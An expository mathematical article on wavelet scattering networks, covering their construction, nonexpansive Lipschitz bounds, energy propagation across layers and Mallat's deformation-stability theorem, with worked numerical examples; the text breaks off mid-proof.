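# Scattering networks and Lipschitz stability: provable robustness of wavelet representations compared with learned features

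## What is a scattering network, and what does it mean for features to be stable?

A scattering network is a convolutional neural network whose filters are fixed wavelets instead of trained weights. It turns a sound or an image into a long list of numbers, called features, that an ordinary classifier can use. Because the designer chooses every filter in advance, we can prove a limit on how much the features can change when the input changes a little. Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* that trained convolutional networks generally lack such guarantees.

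An early preprint, *Classification with Scattering Operators* (2010), already describes the cascade of filters and uses the name "scattering", which refers to the interference of a signal with two wavelets in turn. Mallat (2011) proved the theorems in *Group Invariant Scattering*. Bruna and Mallat (2012) built the version for images in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* and used it to classify handwritten digits and textures.

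### Signals, filters and trained networks

The theory treats a signal as a function f(x). For a sound, x is a moment in time and f(x) is the air pressure at that moment. For a greyscale image, x is a point in the plane and f(x) is the brightness there. The size of a signal is its norm ‖f‖, where ‖f‖² = ∫ |f(x)|² dx is its energy. The distance between two images f and h is ‖f − h‖, which on a pixel grid is the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding pixels.

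Any such function is a sum of waves of different frequencies. The slow waves carry the broad shading of an image and the fast ones its edges and fine texture. A filter changes the mix by convolution:

f ⋆ h(x) = ∫ f(u) h(x − u) du.

Convolving an image f with a filter h means sliding a small pattern h across the image and recording, at every position, a weighted sum of the nearby brightness. This multiplies the strength of each wave in f by the strength of the same wave in h, so a filter passes the frequencies its pattern contains and suppresses the others. A blur, for example, is a low-pass filter. If the image shifts, the filtered image shifts by the same amount.

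A convolutional network stacks such filters in layers. Each layer convolves the previous layer's output with a bank of filters, adds up some of the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every number, such as replacing negative values with zero. The output of one filter is a map of numbers called a channel. The filter weights are learned through training. A program compares the network's answers with the correct labels, calculates how the error depends on each weight, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. Such a network may have billions of filter weights (Mallat 2016, *Understanding deep convolutional networks*). The representation, or feature map, Φ is the part of the network that turns an input f into the numbers the final classifier uses.

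A scattering network keeps the layers and the convolutions and drops the training. Its filters all descend from one wavelet ψ, a short burst of oscillation inside a bump that fades quickly to zero. Bruna and Mallat use the Morlet wavelet,

ψ(x) = C₁ (e^{iξ·x} − C₂) e^{−|x|²/(2σ²)},

in which the constant C₂ makes the average of ψ exactly zero. The wavelet is complex. Its real and imaginary parts are two versions of much the same oscillation, a quarter of a cycle apart. Stretching ψ by factors 2^j and rotating it through L angles θ gives the whole bank, and the label λ = (j, θ) says which member of the bank ψ_λ is. Each doubling of the scale halves both the frequency at which the wavelet is centred and the width of the band around it, so the high-frequency wavelets cover wide bands and the low-frequency ones narrow bands. (The proof of stability under stretching depends on this proportion.)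 A single low-pass filter φ_J, typically a Gaussian blur about 2^J pixels wide, covers the frequencies below the coarsest wavelet.

### Building the transform

Averaging an image is the obvious way to get features that hardly change when the image shifts by a few pixels. The blurred image f ⋆ φ_J is the first output of a scattering network, the coefficient of order zero. It barely changes under shifts much smaller than 2^J, but it loses every detail finer than 2^J.

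The wavelets pick up that detail. Each f ⋆ ψ_λ records where the image contains structure of scale 2^j at orientation θ. But these responses shift along with the image, and averaging them in turn gives nothing at all:

∫ f ⋆ ψ_λ(x) dx = ∫ f(x) dx · ∫ ψ_λ(x) dx = 0,

since the wavelet has zero average. The response swings above and below zero, and the swings cancel. With a window of finite width the cancellation is nearly complete, because ψ_λ and φ_J occupy almost separate frequency bands. No cleverer linear recipe helps. As Mallat observes, every linear transformation of f ⋆ ψ_λ that ignores translations is necessarily zero.

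So a nonlinear step has to come between the wavelet and the average, and the scattering network uses the modulus |f ⋆ ψ_λ|, the absolute value of the complex response. The response has a phase, which turns quickly from pixel to pixel and is sensitive to tiny displacements, and a magnitude, which traces the slow envelope of the oscillation. The modulus throws the phase away. What remains is positive, so that averaging it leaves something:

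S_J[λ₁]f = |f ⋆ ψ_λ₁| ⋆ φ_J.

These are the first-order coefficients. To choose the nonlinear operation, Mallat requires that it commute with deformations (deforming before or after applying it gives the same result) and never increase distances. Any such operation must act on each point separately. If it must also preserve the magnitude at every point, the modulus gives the smoothest results.

For suitable wavelets, one can reconstruct the signal from the unaveraged moduli, up to a constant factor, even though the phase has been discarded. This is possible because neighbouring wavelets overlap and so carry redundant information. Bruna and Mallat therefore attribute the loss of information to the averaging that follows. The average of |f ⋆ ψ_λ₁| over a region measures how much structure of type λ₁ the region contains, but not how that structure is arranged within it.

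A second round of wavelets recovers part of the arrangement. Mallat's example is a signal made of two waves, cos(ξ₁x) + a cos(ξ₂x), whose frequencies lie so close together that both fall into the band of the same wavelet. The envelope then oscillates at the difference of the two frequencies, |ξ₂ − ξ₁|. Anyone who has tuned a guitar knows the effect: tones of 440 and 444 hertz together swell and fade four times a second. A first-order coefficient averaged over several seconds registers the loudness of the band and misses the beating. A second wavelet, tuned to four hertz and applied to the envelope, responds to it, with a strength proportional to a. Taking the modulus again and averaging gives the coefficients of order two,

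S_J[λ₁, λ₂]f = ||f ⋆ ψ_λ₁| ⋆ ψ_λ₂| ⋆ φ_J.

The final average again removes the variation inside the window, a third wavelet could recover some of it, and so on. In general a path p = (λ₁, …, λ_m) is the sequence of wavelets applied in turn, its order is their number m, and

S_J[p]f = ||f ⋆ ψ_λ₁| ⋆ ψ_λ₂| … ⋆ ψ_λm| ⋆ φ_J.

The complete output collects these coefficients over all paths up to a chosen order. Each layer of a scattering network outputs averaged coefficients and passes the unaveraged moduli to the next layer, whereas a trained network usually passes only its last layer to the classifier.

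### Counting and reading the coefficients

Not every path is worth computing. The envelope |f ⋆ ψ_λ₁| is smooth at scales finer than 2^j₁, so a second wavelet of the same or a finer scale finds next to nothing in it. Implementations therefore keep only paths along which the scale increases. With J scales there are J(J−1)/2 increasing pairs of scales, and each of the two wavelets can have any of L orientations. Up to order two this gives

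1 + JL + L²J(J−1)/2

channels, the count that both Oyallon and colleagues and *Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021) give. For J = 3 and L = 8 it comes to 1 + 24 + 192 = 217. A colour image has three brightness maps, for red, green and blue, and the network treats each separately, so it produces 651 channels in all.

The reason for stopping at order two is that longer paths carry little energy. Bruna and Mallat measured the share of energy at each order on the Caltech-101 photographs, after subtracting each picture's mean brightness and using a different family of wavelets (cubic splines). The table lists their percentages alongside the number of channels.

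| Order | Channels in general | Channels at J = 3, L = 8 | Energy at J = 3 | Energy at J = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 76.29% | 0% |
| 1 | JL | 24 | 21.92% | 73.37% |
| 2 | L²J(J−1)/2 | 192 | 1.54% | 21.98% |
| 3 | L³J(J−1)(J−2)/6 | 512 | 0.02% | 3.56% |

At J = 3, adding a third order would more than triple the number of channels to capture only 0.02% of the energy. At J = 7, the averaging window is about 128 pixels wide and removes far more, so the second order carries more than a fifth of the energy. Energy is also only a rough guide to usefulness, since a small coefficient may be the one that separates two classes.

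The averaged maps are smooth, so it is enough to keep one value for every block of 2^J by 2^J pixels. At J = 3, a greyscale image produces 217 values for every 64 pixels, or about 3.4 per pixel, so the representation is larger than the image. At J = 5, there are 681 channels, but each block holds 1,024 pixels, so the representation is about two thirds the size of the image.

A coefficient can be interpreted from its path, which fixes the scales and orientations that can contribute to it before the network has seen any data. A first-order coefficient measures roughly how much energy the image has near a given place, at one scale and one orientation. This is close to what SIFT measures, a hand-designed image descriptor that dominated computer vision before trained networks took over. A second-order coefficient measures how features of the small scale 2^j₁ and orientation θ₁ cluster at the larger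 scale 2^j₂ along the orientation θ₂. *Probing the cold neutral medium through HI emission morphology* (2022), a study of hydrogen gas between the stars, uses this interpretation. In a synthetic image, raising the coefficients with θ₁ = θ₂ produced more linear textures, while raising those with the two orientations at right angles made the features softer.

Second-order coefficients can also distinguish images that first-order coefficients cannot. Bruna and Mallat compared a photographed texture with an artificial random texture that had the same distribution of energy over frequencies. They measured the squared distance between the photographed texture's coefficients and the artificial texture's average coefficients, then divided it by the typical squared distance of the artificial texture's own samples from that average. The ratio was 1 at order one, so the photograph was no further from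 the average than an ordinary sample of the artificial texture, and 5 at order two.

The channels of a trained network have no such labels. Oyallon and colleagues note that wavelet-like patterns appear in the first layer of AlexNet, the trained network that set off the deep-learning boom in image recognition in 2012. But someone has to find these patterns by inspection after training, and deeper layers are harder to interpret. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, set a network's initial weights so that it computes exactly a scattering transform, but they warn that unrestricted training can move the weights to values with no clear relation to that algorithm. They call this the algorithmic alignment gap, and they limit how far the weights can move. Even with fixed filters, only the features are readable, and it can still be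 hard to follow how a classifier combines 217 channels at hundreds of positions to reach a decision.

### Two kinds of stability

Features are stable if they change little when the input changes little. Whether they are stable depends on which of two measures of input change we use.

The simpler one is the distance ‖f − h‖ between the old input and the new. A representation Φ is Lipschitz if there is a constant C such that, for all inputs f and h,

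‖Φ(f) − Φ(h)‖ ≤ C ‖f − h‖.

The smallest C for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant of Φ, the largest factor by which Φ can stretch the distance between two inputs. If C is at most 1, Φ never increases distances and is called nonexpansive. Scattering networks have this property. Sifre (2014) explains in *Rigid-Motion Scattering For Image Classification* that if a disturbance n is added to an image f, then ‖Φ(f + n) − Φ(f)‖ ≤ ‖n‖. This bound holds for any n, including camera noise and patterns designed by an adversary.

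The second kind of stability concerns changes that move the content of an image about. A deformation L_τ displaces each point x by an amount τ(x) that varies smoothly from place to place:

L_τ f(x) = f(x − τ(x)).

If τ is constant, the whole image shifts. If τ(x) = sx, the image stretches by roughly the fraction s. The derivatives ∇τ say how much the displacement differs between neighbouring points, and their largest size, ‖∇τ‖∞, measures how strongly the deformation distorts shapes: it changes the distance between any two points by a factor between 1 − ‖∇τ‖∞ and 1 + ‖∇τ‖∞. For a pure shift ‖∇τ‖∞ is zero, and for the stretch it is s. As long as it stays below 1 the image does not fold over itself. Bruna and Mallat call Φ stable to deformations if

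‖Φ(L_τ f) − Φ(f)‖ ≤ C ‖f‖ ‖∇τ‖∞.

This does not follow from the first inequality, because a slight deformation can change an image by much more than the size of the deformation. Let f be a white bar on a black background, equal to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and 0 elsewhere, so that ‖f‖ = 1. If it is stretched by one percent, the right-hand edge moves by about 0.01, and the strip it crosses changes from black to white. The squared distance between the two signals is the width of the strip, 0.01, so the distance is 0.1, ten times the size of the stretch. For a stretch of one hundredth of a percent, the distance is 0.01, a hundred times the stretch. The ratio grows without limit as the stretch gets smaller, so no constant C works, and raw pixels are not stable to deformations. A pure shift by a distance c is even worse, because it changes the signal by √(2c), while the deformation inequality,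 with ∇τ = 0, allows no change.

A small deformation changes pixel values more when the image has fine texture. If an image with black and white stripes five pixels wide is stretched by one percent from its left border, the stripes 500 pixels from that border move by five pixels. Black and white swap places there, so that region becomes the negative of the original, although most people would call the two pictures the same. A nonexpansive Φ guarantees only that the features change no more than the pixels did, so in this case they can still change a great deal.

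A representation that ignores shifts can still be unstable to small stretches. A signal's Fourier magnitudes, which record the strength of each frequency but not its phase, do not change when the signal shifts. But a slight stretch moves a pure wave of frequency ξ to a slightly different frequency, and if the signal's energy sits in a narrow peak, the new peak no longer overlaps the old one. The same stretch moves the peak further at higher frequencies.

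A scattering network with a finite window ignores shifts only approximately, so its guarantee needs one more term. Sifre's definition has room for it:

‖Φ(L_τ f) − Φ(f)‖ ≤ (C₁ ‖τ‖∞ + C₂ ‖∇τ‖∞) ‖f‖,

where ‖τ‖∞ is the largest displacement of any point. For scattering, C₁ shrinks in proportion to 2^−J, so each doubling of the window halves the price of a shift. C₂ does not shrink in this way, and for good reason. Bruna and Mallat point out that enough bending turns a handwritten one into a seven. Features that ignored all deformations would confuse the two digits, so the inequality asks only that the features move in proportion to the bending.

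A map can easily satisfy both inequalities by discarding information. One that sends every image to the same number satisfies them with C = 0, and the plain blur f ⋆ φ_J satisfies them because it removes the fine detail that causes instability. Mallat proved that scattering, with suitable wavelets and paths of every length, has both kinds of stability and also satisfies ‖Φ(f)‖ = ‖f‖, which means the features have the same energy as the signal.

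## Why can a scattering network never amplify a change to its input?

Each layer of a scattering network splits its input with filters and then takes the modulus of the wavelet responses. The filters preserve the distance between two inputs, and the modulus can reduce that distance but never increase it. Mallat uses these two facts to show that a single layer cannot increase the distance, and then shows that the same is true of stacked layers.

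### One layer

Write f̂(ω) for the complex number that gives the strength and phase of the wave of frequency ω in f. With a suitable normalisation, the energy of a signal is the sum of the energies of its waves, ‖f‖² = ∫ |f̂(ω)|² dω, and convolving f with a filter ψ_λ multiplies f̂(ω) by ψ̂_λ(ω). The designer chooses the filters so that at every frequency

|φ̂_J(ω)|² + Σ_λ |ψ̂_λ(ω)|² = 1.

This is the Littlewood–Paley condition. The filters overlap, but the shares of a wave's energy that they pass always add up to the whole. (A real signal has equal energy at ω and −ω, so for sounds and images the condition need only hold on average over the two, and half the orientations are enough.) Multiplying by |f̂(ω)|² and integrating gives

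‖f ⋆ φ_J‖² + Σ_λ ‖f ⋆ ψ_λ‖² = ‖f‖².

Filters with this property form a Parseval filter bank. Because convolution is linear, the equation also holds for f − h, so the filters preserve the distance between f and h.

The modulus acts on each complex number separately. In the complex plane, |a| and |b| are the distances of a and b from zero, and these cannot differ by more than the distance between a and b:

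||a| − |b|| ≤ |a − b|.

If θ is the angle between a and b, taking the modulus lowers their squared distance by 2|a||b|(1 − cos θ). That is nothing when the phases agree and most when they are opposite. Applying the inequality at every position of every wavelet response gives the bound for one layer:

‖f ⋆ φ_J − h ⋆ φ_J‖² + Σ_λ ‖ |f ⋆ ψ_λ| − |h ⋆ ψ_λ| ‖² ≤ ‖f − h‖².

### An example with four samples

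Take signals of four samples arranged in a circle, so that the last sample is next to the first. One filter averages neighbours, (f(n) + f(n+1))/2, and the other takes half their difference, (f(n) − f(n+1))/2. Together they form a Parseval filter bank, because for any two real numbers

((a + b)/2)² + ((a − b)/2)² = (a² + b²)/2,

and going round the circle counts every sample twice. Let f = (4, 2, 6, 8) and g = (4, 6, 6, 8). They differ by 4 in a single sample, so their distance is 4. The table follows them through two layers.

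| Step | From f | From g | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (4, 2, 6, 8) | (4, 6, 6, 8) | 16 |
| Averages (output of order 0) | (3, 4, 7, 6) | (5, 6, 7, 6) | 8 |
| Differences | (1, −2, −1, 2) | (−1, 0, −1, 2) | 8 |
| Moduli of the differences | (1, 2, 1, 2) | (1, 0, 1, 2) | 4 |
| Averages of these moduli (output of order 1) | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 2 |
| Differences of these moduli | (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 2 |
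| Moduli again | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 |

Without the modulus, the squared distance after one layer is 8 + 8 = 16, so the distance is still 4. With the modulus, the squared distance is 8 + 4 = 12, and the distance falls to √12 ≈ 3.46. The whole loss comes from the first position, where the difference is 1 for f and −1 for g, and the modulus makes both 1. At the second position, −2 and 0 become 2 and 0, which are just as far apart. After the second layer, the squared distance falls to 8 + 2 + 0 = 10, again because some signs differ.

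### Any number of layers

A scattering network outputs coefficients at every layer, but small distances between the outputs for two inputs cannot add up to a large one across layers. The squared distances at all layers together sum to at most the squared distance between the inputs.

For a path p, let U[p]f be the unaveraged modulus at its end, with U[p]f = f for the empty path. Let D_m be the sum of ‖U[p]f − U[p]h‖² over all paths of order m, and let A_m be the same sum for the averaged outputs S_J[p]f and S_J[p]h. Each U[p]f is an input to the next layer. Summing the one-layer bound over all paths of order m therefore gives

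A_m + D_{m+1} ≤ D_m.

The outputs of a layer take their part of the squared distance, and at most the rest goes on to the next layer. Adding these inequalities from m = 0 to m = M cancels the intermediate terms:

A_0 + A_1 + … + A_M + D_{M+1} ≤ D_0 = ‖f − h‖².

The squared distance between the features of f and h is the sum of the terms A_0 to A_M. Since D_{M+1} is not negative, ‖Sf − Sh‖ ≤ ‖f − h‖ at whatever layer the network ends. The filters of a trained network generally do not satisfy such a condition. Mallat also proves that widening the averaging window from 2^J to 2^{J+1} never increases the distance between two signals' features.

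This result does not depend on the shape of the wavelets. Getter and Trapasso (2026), in *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering*, point out that it holds for other Parseval filter banks and for more general nonlinear functions than the modulus. A designer who wanted only a nonexpansive network could therefore choose filters very freely.

### Does the network just discard information?

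A constant map is nonexpansive too. To see that scattering, unlike such a map, can keep the signal's energy, set h = 0 in the argument above. The modulus preserves the norm of a signal, so every inequality becomes an equation. If W_N(f) is the total energy of the unaveraged moduli of order N, then

(energy of the outputs of orders 0 to N − 1) + W_N(f) = ‖f‖².

In the example, f has energy 16 + 4 + 36 + 64 = 120. The zero-order output contains 110 of this energy and the first-order output contains 9. The remaining 1 is in the constant signal (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which the next average leaves unchanged, so a third-order path receives no energy. In general, the full network satisfies ‖Sf‖ = ‖f‖ exactly when W_N(f) tends to zero as N grows. The network then maps no nonzero signal to zero, and its smallest possible Lipschitz constant is 1 because it preserves the distance from f to the zero signal.

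A map can conserve energy without conserving information. For example, the map that sends f to the single number ‖f‖ is nonexpansive and conserves energy, but it discards everything else about the signal. With suitable wavelets, one can reconstruct a single layer's input from its output, and Bruna and Mallat add that the reconstruction varies continuously with that output. Inverting a whole network is harder. A network cut off at some order discards its last set of unaveraged moduli, and the small error this causes accumulates as one inverts layer after layer. Scattering networks also discard some information by design. A fine texture and its photographic negative have identical moduli, so only the blurred image f ⋆ φ_J could distinguish them, and it contains almost nothing of a fine texture.

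### How the modulus moves energy to low frequencies

Whether W_N(f) tends to zero depends on how the modulus changes frequencies. A response f ⋆ ψ_λ at scale 2^j occupies a frequency band whose width and centre are both of order 2^{−j}. As Waldspurger (2016) explains in *Exponential decay of scattering coefficients*, its modulus tends to occupy a band of the same width centred at zero, so its frequencies are lower overall. The window φ_J captures the part below 2^{−J}. The next wavelets capture the rest, and another modulus lowers its frequencies again. The number of layers needed to bring energy down into the window's band is therefore roughly proportional to the number of octaves (doublings of frequency) by which it starts above that band.

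Mallat makes part of this picture exact with a short lemma. Multiplying f ⋆ ψ_λ by e^{−iηx} changes its phase but not its modulus, and averaging a function's modulus with a positive window gives at least the modulus of the function's average. So averaging |f ⋆ ψ_λ| with a positive window captures at least as much energy as filtering f ⋆ ψ_λ with the same window shifted to frequency η, for any η. When η is in the middle of the wavelet's band, the shifted window captures a large part of the energy of f ⋆ ψ_λ, so the average does too.

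To turn the lemma into a theorem, Mallat needs the window and the wavelet to match. A wavelet is admissible if there are a frequency η and a positive window ρ, with ρ̂(0) = 1 and |ρ̂(ω)| ≤ |φ̂(2ω)|, for which the function

Ψ̂(ω) = |ρ̂(ω − η)|² − Σ_{k≥1} k (1 − |ρ̂(2^{−k}(ω − η))|²)

satisfies, for some α > 0 and all ω with 1 ≤ |ω| ≤ 2,

Σ_j Σ_r Ψ̂(2^{−j}r^{−1}ω) |ψ̂(2^{−j}r^{−1}ω)|² ≥ α.

Here φ is the low-pass filter before scaling, and the sums run over all scales j and rotations r. The term |ρ̂(ω − η)|² measures what the window is guaranteed to capture, and the sum over k is a penalty for what it may not capture. A wavelet can meet this condition if its frequency band, shifted down by η, nearly coincides with the window's. For admissible wavelets, Mallat proves that W_N(f) tends to zero and ‖Sf‖ = ‖f‖ for every signal of finite energy. Admissibility is hard to check, however. Mallat gives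 one example, a cubic-spline wavelet in one dimension, for which α = 0.2766 numerically.

Waldspurger replaced admissibility with three simpler conditions, for real signals in one dimension:

- The Littlewood–Paley sum is at most 1 at every frequency. Otherwise the filters could amplify some waves, and the energy in long paths might not fall.
- Every wavelet responds at least as strongly to a positive frequency ω as to −ω, and at each ω at least one wavelet responds more strongly. Real wavelets fail here. The modulus of the complex wave e^{iξx} is constant, but the modulus of cos(ξx) oscillates at 2ξ, so part of the energy moves up instead of down.
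- Near zero frequency |ψ̂(ω)| shrinks slightly faster than |ω|, at least like |ω|^{1+ε} for some ε > 0.

Waldspurger says the theorem covers Morlet wavelets. Strictly, a Morlet wavelet with the single correction C₂ narrowly fails the last condition, because its response near zero shrinks only in proportion to |ω|. A second correction term would fix this, and Waldspurger leaves open whether the theorem needs the condition.

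Under these conditions there are constants r > 0 and a > 1 such that, for all N ≥ 2,

W_N(f) ≤ ∫ |f̂(ω)|² (1 − e^{−2(ω/(r aᴺ))²}) dω.

The factor in brackets is close to 0 for frequencies well below r aᴺ and close to 1 above it. Layer N therefore retains almost none of the input's energy at frequencies well below this cutoff, which grows exponentially with depth. As depth increases, the energy remaining from any fixed frequency goes to zero, and if the Littlewood–Paley sum is exactly 1, all of the input's energy ends up in the outputs.

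### How fast the remainder shrinks

Waldspurger's bound is weaker for signals with a lot of energy at very high frequencies, because the cutoff takes many layers to reach those frequencies. *Energy Propagation in Scattering Convolution Networks Can Be Arbitrarily Slow* (Führ and Getter, 2024) proves that no better analysis could remove this dependence on the signal.

Their construction starts from any sequence E₁ ≥ E₂ ≥ … that tends to zero, however slowly, and a signal f₀ of energy 1 whose frequencies lie within one octave. Squeezing f₀ by a factor 2^m raises all its frequencies by m octaves without changing its energy. For each k, if m is large enough, the squeezed copy still has at least half its energy in the unaveraged moduli of order k, because most of the energy has not yet moved down to low frequencies. The signal f is the sum of these copies, with the k-th scaled to have energy E_k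 − E_{k+1} and with gaps between their frequency bands so that they pass through separate wavelets. At depth N, the copies from the N-th onwards still hold at least half their energy, and their energies add up to E_N, so W_N(f) ≥ E_N/2 for every N.

Führ and Getter show that, for any prescribed rate of decay, the signals whose remainder shrinks more slowly are dense, meaning that every signal has one arbitrarily close to it. For wavelets with a limited frequency band, signals whose remainder shrinks quickly are also dense, so an arbitrarily small change to the input can switch between fast and slow decay.

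Unlike wavelets, Gabor filters have the same bandwidth at every frequency, so a single modulus moves a response from any frequency into a band of fixed width around zero. For these filters, Führ and Getter obtain W_N(f) ≤ C αᴺ ‖f‖², with explicit constants C and α < 1 that are the same for all signals. A wavelet's bandwidth grows with its frequency, and energy that starts at a higher frequency has further to move toward zero.

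With wavelets, we can guarantee fast decay only if we know something about the signal. A signal has Sobolev regularity H^s if ∫ |f̂(ω)|² (1 + |ω|²)^s dω is finite, so a larger s means less energy at high frequencies. In one dimension, for wavelets that each cover two octaves, Führ and Getter prove that W_N(f) is eventually at most a constant times 0.6^{2sN} for s up to 1. For larger s, the guaranteed factor stays at 0.36 per layer. The white bar on a black background has sharp edges, so it has regularity H^s only for s below 1/2, and its guaranteed factor is just above 0.6 per layer.

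In practice, networks stop at order two or three. The nonexpansive bound still holds because the proof works at any depth, but the features lack the energy W₃(f) or W₄(f). Führ and Getter treat this missing energy as a lower bound on the information lost. In Bruna and Mallat's measurements on photographs, the missing share is larger at J = 7 than at J = 3, as the theory predicts. Widening the window by a factor of 2^m has the same effect on W_N as raising the signal by m octaves, so for a fixed number of layers the missing share tends to 100% as the window grows without limit.

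A digital image cannot be one of these slowly decaying signals, because they need energy at higher and higher frequencies and the image's pixel spacing sets a highest frequency. Its width also limits the window, and with J scales, a path of increasing scales contains at most J wavelets. The nearest real case is an image dominated by texture close to the pixel scale and analyzed with a very wide window, where a third or fourth order may be worth computing. For applications that need high orders, Waldspurger advises redesigning those layers, because so little energy reaches them in the standard construction.

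## Why do its features change little when the input is stretched or bent?

Mallat's proof that scattering features are stable under small deformations uses two facts besides the nonexpansive bound: a wavelet's bandwidth grows in proportion to its frequency, and the modulus commutes with deformations. The bound alone is not enough because even a slight stretch may change the pixels a great deal.

### Fourier magnitudes and a one percent stretch

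Fourier magnitudes |f̂(ω)| ignore shifts because shifting a signal by c multiplies f̂(ω) by e^{−icω}, which has magnitude 1. To measure how much stretching changes them, Mallat takes a wave of frequency ξ inside a smooth window θ, f(x) = e^{iξx} θ(x). Its Fourier magnitudes form a single peak around ξ, and the peak is narrow if the window is wide. Stretching the signal by a small fraction s gives f((1 − s)x) and moves the peak to (1 − s)ξ. A one percent stretch therefore moves a peak at frequency 100 by 1 and a peak at frequency 1000 by 10.

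Suppose the peak is a Gaussian, proportional to exp(−(ω − ξ)²/(2b²)), with width b = 2. If we ignore the slight change in its height and width, moving it by a distance δ changes the Fourier magnitudes by

‖f‖ √(2(1 − e^{−δ²/(4b²)})).

For a one percent stretch this gives:

| Frequency ξ | Movement of the peak | Change in Fourier magnitudes | Change divided by ‖f‖ and the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
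| 10 | 0.1 | 0.035 ‖f‖ | 3.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.35 ‖f‖ | 35 |
| 1000 | 10 | 1.41 ‖f‖ | 141 |

At frequency 1000 the old and new peaks barely overlap, and the change is √2 ‖f‖, the most that moving a peak can produce. Deformation stability would need a constant C at least as large as every number in the last column, and those numbers have no upper limit. For example, at frequency 100,000, a stretch of 0.01 percent also moves the peak by 10, so the change is about 14,000 times the stretch.

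Another way to ignore shifts is to align every image on an anchor point, such as the place where some filter responds most strongly. Bruna and Mallat show that this is no more stable than using Fourier magnitudes. The distance between two aligned images is at least 1/(2π) times the distance between their Fourier magnitudes for any choice of anchor, so a stretch that changes the magnitudes a lot also changes the aligned images a lot.

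### Why wider bands help

*The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering* explains that a deformation whose derivatives have size ε shifts energy near frequency R by about εR. Because this shift grows with R, no fixed bandwidth is wide enough at every frequency. A band whose width is a fixed fraction of its centre frequency is always wide compared with the shift, provided ε is small.

If each channel's response is a Gaussian with a width of one quarter of its centre frequency, a channel centred at 1000 has a width of 250. A one percent stretch moves a wave from 1000 to 990, and the response to it falls by less than 0.1 percent. The response changes more on the flank of the band, where a wave moves from 1250 to 1237.5 and the response rises from 0.61 to 0.64 of its peak. The change is never much more than 3 percent of the peak. The percentages are the same for a channel centred at 10,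 because its width is 2.5 and the stretch moves a wave at its centre by 0.1.

For example, a one percent stretch turned part of the striped image into its negative. The wavelet response changes sign there, but this does not affect its modulus. The modulus changes only because the stripes are now one percent further apart, and for the channel above it changes by at most about 3 percent of the peak.

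We can also describe the effect by comparing filtering before the stretch with filtering after it. In one dimension, stretching a signal and then filtering it with ψ gives the same result as filtering the original with a slightly narrower wavelet, ψ^s(x) = ψ(x/(1 − s))/(1 − s), and then stretching the output. The two orders therefore differ only because ψ^s differs from ψ. The difference between the two orders is the commutator, written [A, B] = AB − BA for operations A and B. At frequency ω, the two filters differ by about s |ω ψ̂′(ω)|. Changing the wavelet's scale moves this error to other frequencies without making it larger.

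### The stability theorem

Let U_n f stand for all the unaveraged moduli of order n taken together, so that ‖U_n f‖² is the energy W_n(f) still inside the network at that depth. Mallat's theorem requires an admissible wavelet and filters φ and ψ that are twice differentiable and fade quickly away from zero. There is then a constant C such that, for every τ with continuous second derivatives and ‖∇τ‖∞ ≤ 1/2, and for every f for which the sum below is finite,

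‖S_J L_τ f − S_J f‖ ≤ C (‖U_0 f‖ + ‖U_1 f‖ + ‖U_2 f‖ + …) K(τ),

where

K(τ) = 2^−J ‖τ‖∞ + ‖∇τ‖∞ max(log(‖Δτ‖∞/‖∇τ‖∞), 1) + ‖Hτ‖∞.

For a network that uses only paths of length below m,

‖S_J L_τ f − S_J f‖ ≤ C m ‖f‖ K(τ).

The usual network of order two has m = 3, because its paths have length 0, 1 or 2. The parts of K(τ) measure different features of the deformation:

- 2^−J ‖τ‖∞ is the largest displacement as a fraction of the averaging window. A pure shift contributes only to this term.
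- ‖∇τ‖∞ is the strongest local distortion.
- ‖Δτ‖∞ is the largest difference between the displacements of any two points. Dividing it by ‖∇τ‖∞ gives a length, namely the distance over which the strongest distortion would have to persist to produce that difference. For a uniform stretch this is the width of the image. The logarithm grows with the number of octaves between one unit of length and that distance, and Mallat notes that max(J, 1) can take its place.
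- ‖Hτ‖∞ is the largest second derivative of τ, which measures how quickly the distortion varies from place to place. It is zero for a uniform stretch. A ripple with a wavelength of 10 pixels has a second derivative five times as large as a ripple with a wavelength of 50 pixels and the same ‖∇τ‖∞.

K(τ) does not depend on the signal's frequency, so for a network of fixed depth, the same bound covers smooth shading and the finest texture. The factor m comes from adding up one error per layer. No layer increases the signal's energy, so each ‖U_n f‖ is at most ‖f‖, and their sum over m layers is at most m‖f‖.

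For photographs, the sum is smaller. With J = 5, Bruna and Mallat measured 44.6 percent of the energy in the order-zero output and 45.26 percent in the first-order output. If the whole network conserves energy, 55.4 percent remains after one layer of moduli and 10.1 percent after two. The norms before the first layer, after one layer and after two are then 1, 0.74 and 0.32 times ‖f‖, which add up to about 2.1 times ‖f‖, compared with 3 in the general bound.

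K(τ) contains a logarithm and second derivatives, neither of which appears in the simple definition of deformation stability. Bruna and Mallat give a shorter version for signals that vanish outside a bounded region:

‖S_J L_τ f − S_J f‖ ≤ C m ‖f‖ (2^−J ‖τ‖∞ + ‖∇τ‖∞).

In this version the constant absorbs the logarithm, and the second derivatives have to be small enough to neglect. Nicola and Trapasso (2022), in *Stability of the scattering transform for deformations with minimal regularity*, describe a bound without the logarithm, the second-derivative term or the factor m as an open problem for general signals of finite energy. They also correct Mallat's assumption that the filters and their derivatives decay like (1 + |x|)^{−d−2} in dimension d, because the proof seems to need one more power of decay. Gaussian and Morlet filters satisfy both conditions, since they decay faster than any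 power.

### Splitting the error

The proof compares S_J L_τ f, the features of the deformed signal, with S_J f, the features of the original. Between these two, Mallat inserts L_τ S_J f, which we get by computing the features of the original and then deforming each feature map. The triangle inequality gives

‖S_J L_τ f − S_J f‖ ≤ ‖L_τ S_J f − S_J f‖ + ‖S_J L_τ f − L_τ S_J f‖.

The first term on the right is the averaging part. Every feature map is the result of blurring some U[p]f with the window φ_J. Moving the points of a blurred map by a small fraction of the window's width changes it only slightly, because its values vary slowly over that distance. Writing A_J for the blur, Mallat expands φ_J(x − τ(x) − u) − φ_J(x − u) in terms of the slope of φ_J and obtains

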